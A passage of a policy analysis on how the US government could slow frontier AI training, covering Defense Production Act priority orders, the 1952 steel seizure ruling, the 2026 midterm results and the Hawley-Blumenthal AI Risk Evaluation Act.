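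Title I is the most promising of these for a slowdown, though it would work indirectly. Suppose a laboratory rents 100,000 chips from a cloud company, and the Pentagon places a priority order for 60,000 of them, which the company has to fill first. If the company has no spare chips, the laboratory's training run continues on 40,000 and takes at least two and a half times as long. The Pentagon would need a defence purpose for its order, and a laboratory with its own data centre might argue that it can't be given such an order because it doesn't sell computing power.

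Hegseth's threat against Anthropic in February 2026 prompted a legal analysis of the Defense Production Act in Lawfare, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) also carried. The analysis describes Title I as the law's core power to compel companies, and using it as a huge escalation from the reporting that Biden required under Title VII. It warns that a law meant for steel mills and tank factories is an awkward fit for a dispute about AI safeguards, and that whether an order is legally defensible depends on exactly what the government demands. An order to sell an existing product is easier to defend than an order to build a different one, or to build nothing.

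The Act may not be fully in force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), all but certain provisions would expire on 30 September 2026. The Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a House bill that would extend the Act by five years, but it is unclear whether Congress has since renewed it. The main powers also lapsed in the autumn of 2025, so a president could receive a warning while they are lapsed again.

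A takeover would be harder to justify. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953, though CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* observes that some people think the act lets the government take over whole industries. In 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he could not do so without authority from Congress.

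That ruling came eight weeks after the seizure. A president who illegally stopped a training run might therefore delay it by several weeks before losing in court, which could matter if AI were improving quickly. Judges might also be more lenient if the government could show an immediate danger, but they would want evidence, which the government mostly lacks.

Officials would probably begin by asking companies to cooperate voluntarily. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 in June 2026 although no law required it to. The same approach could work for a pause of a few weeks, especially with companies that have already called for one. It would work less well if one company refused, because those that paused would fall behind it.

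### What could change the forecast?

The midterm elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. According to AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate*, voters were angry about prices, the war with Iran and government corruption, so the result was not a vote on AI. There are some signs of local hostility to the industry. The News International's *2026 US midterms likely to reshape cybersecurity, AI policy* reports that voters rejected all but one of 41 ballot measures on data centres, and presents this as resistance to new building.

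The new Democratic majority can investigate more easily than it can legislate. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) predicts that both chambers will investigate the administration. Committees can also demand documents and testimony from AI companies. If a White House office heard a warning and kept quiet, a committee chairman could now hold a hearing about it. This makes supervision more likely, or at least makes a warning harder for officials to ignore.

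Trump keeps his veto, and he told an interviewer before the vote that he would become "Mr. Veto", though he added that at some point "we'll probably make deals". Democrats will have some bargaining power, because the government cannot run without the 12 annual spending bills. They could use those bills to refuse money for a crash programme, or offer Trump other things he wants in return for requiring laboratories to disclose more. But they could not easily force him to slow private research.

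The strictest bipartisan proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Hawley's office. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers above a threshold of computing power would have to take part before they could put a model on the market.

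The tests in Senator Hawley's bill would cover weaponisation and loss of control, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. The Energy Department would also gather evidence for possible rules on superintelligence. Violations would bring a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. A laboratory with tens of billions of dollars in revenue might pay the minimum, $365 million a year, to stay ahead, though the fine could be higher.

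Supporters see the bill as a foundation for stronger rules. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, calls the bill "an exciting step" despite some small problems. As a response to self-accelerating AI, the bill has the same weakness as Trump's June order, because it covers models only when a company is about to release them. The disclosure rules that Whitesides, Harrigan and Trahan have proposed would deal with that more directly.

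None of these bills appears to have become law. Any that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Before then, sponsors could try to attach parts of them to a larger bill. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) notes that Congress must deal with government funding by 11 December and also hopes to finish the annual defence bill.

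An emergency could make Congress move much faster. Egan and colleagues note that ordinary federal rules often take two or three years, but that in March 2020 Congress and the president agreed on a huge pandemic relief law in slightly over a week. By then the virus was killing Americans, and almost everyone in Washington accepted that it was dangerous. But a warning of self-accelerating AI might come without any visible harm, and many people in Washington might see it as good news.
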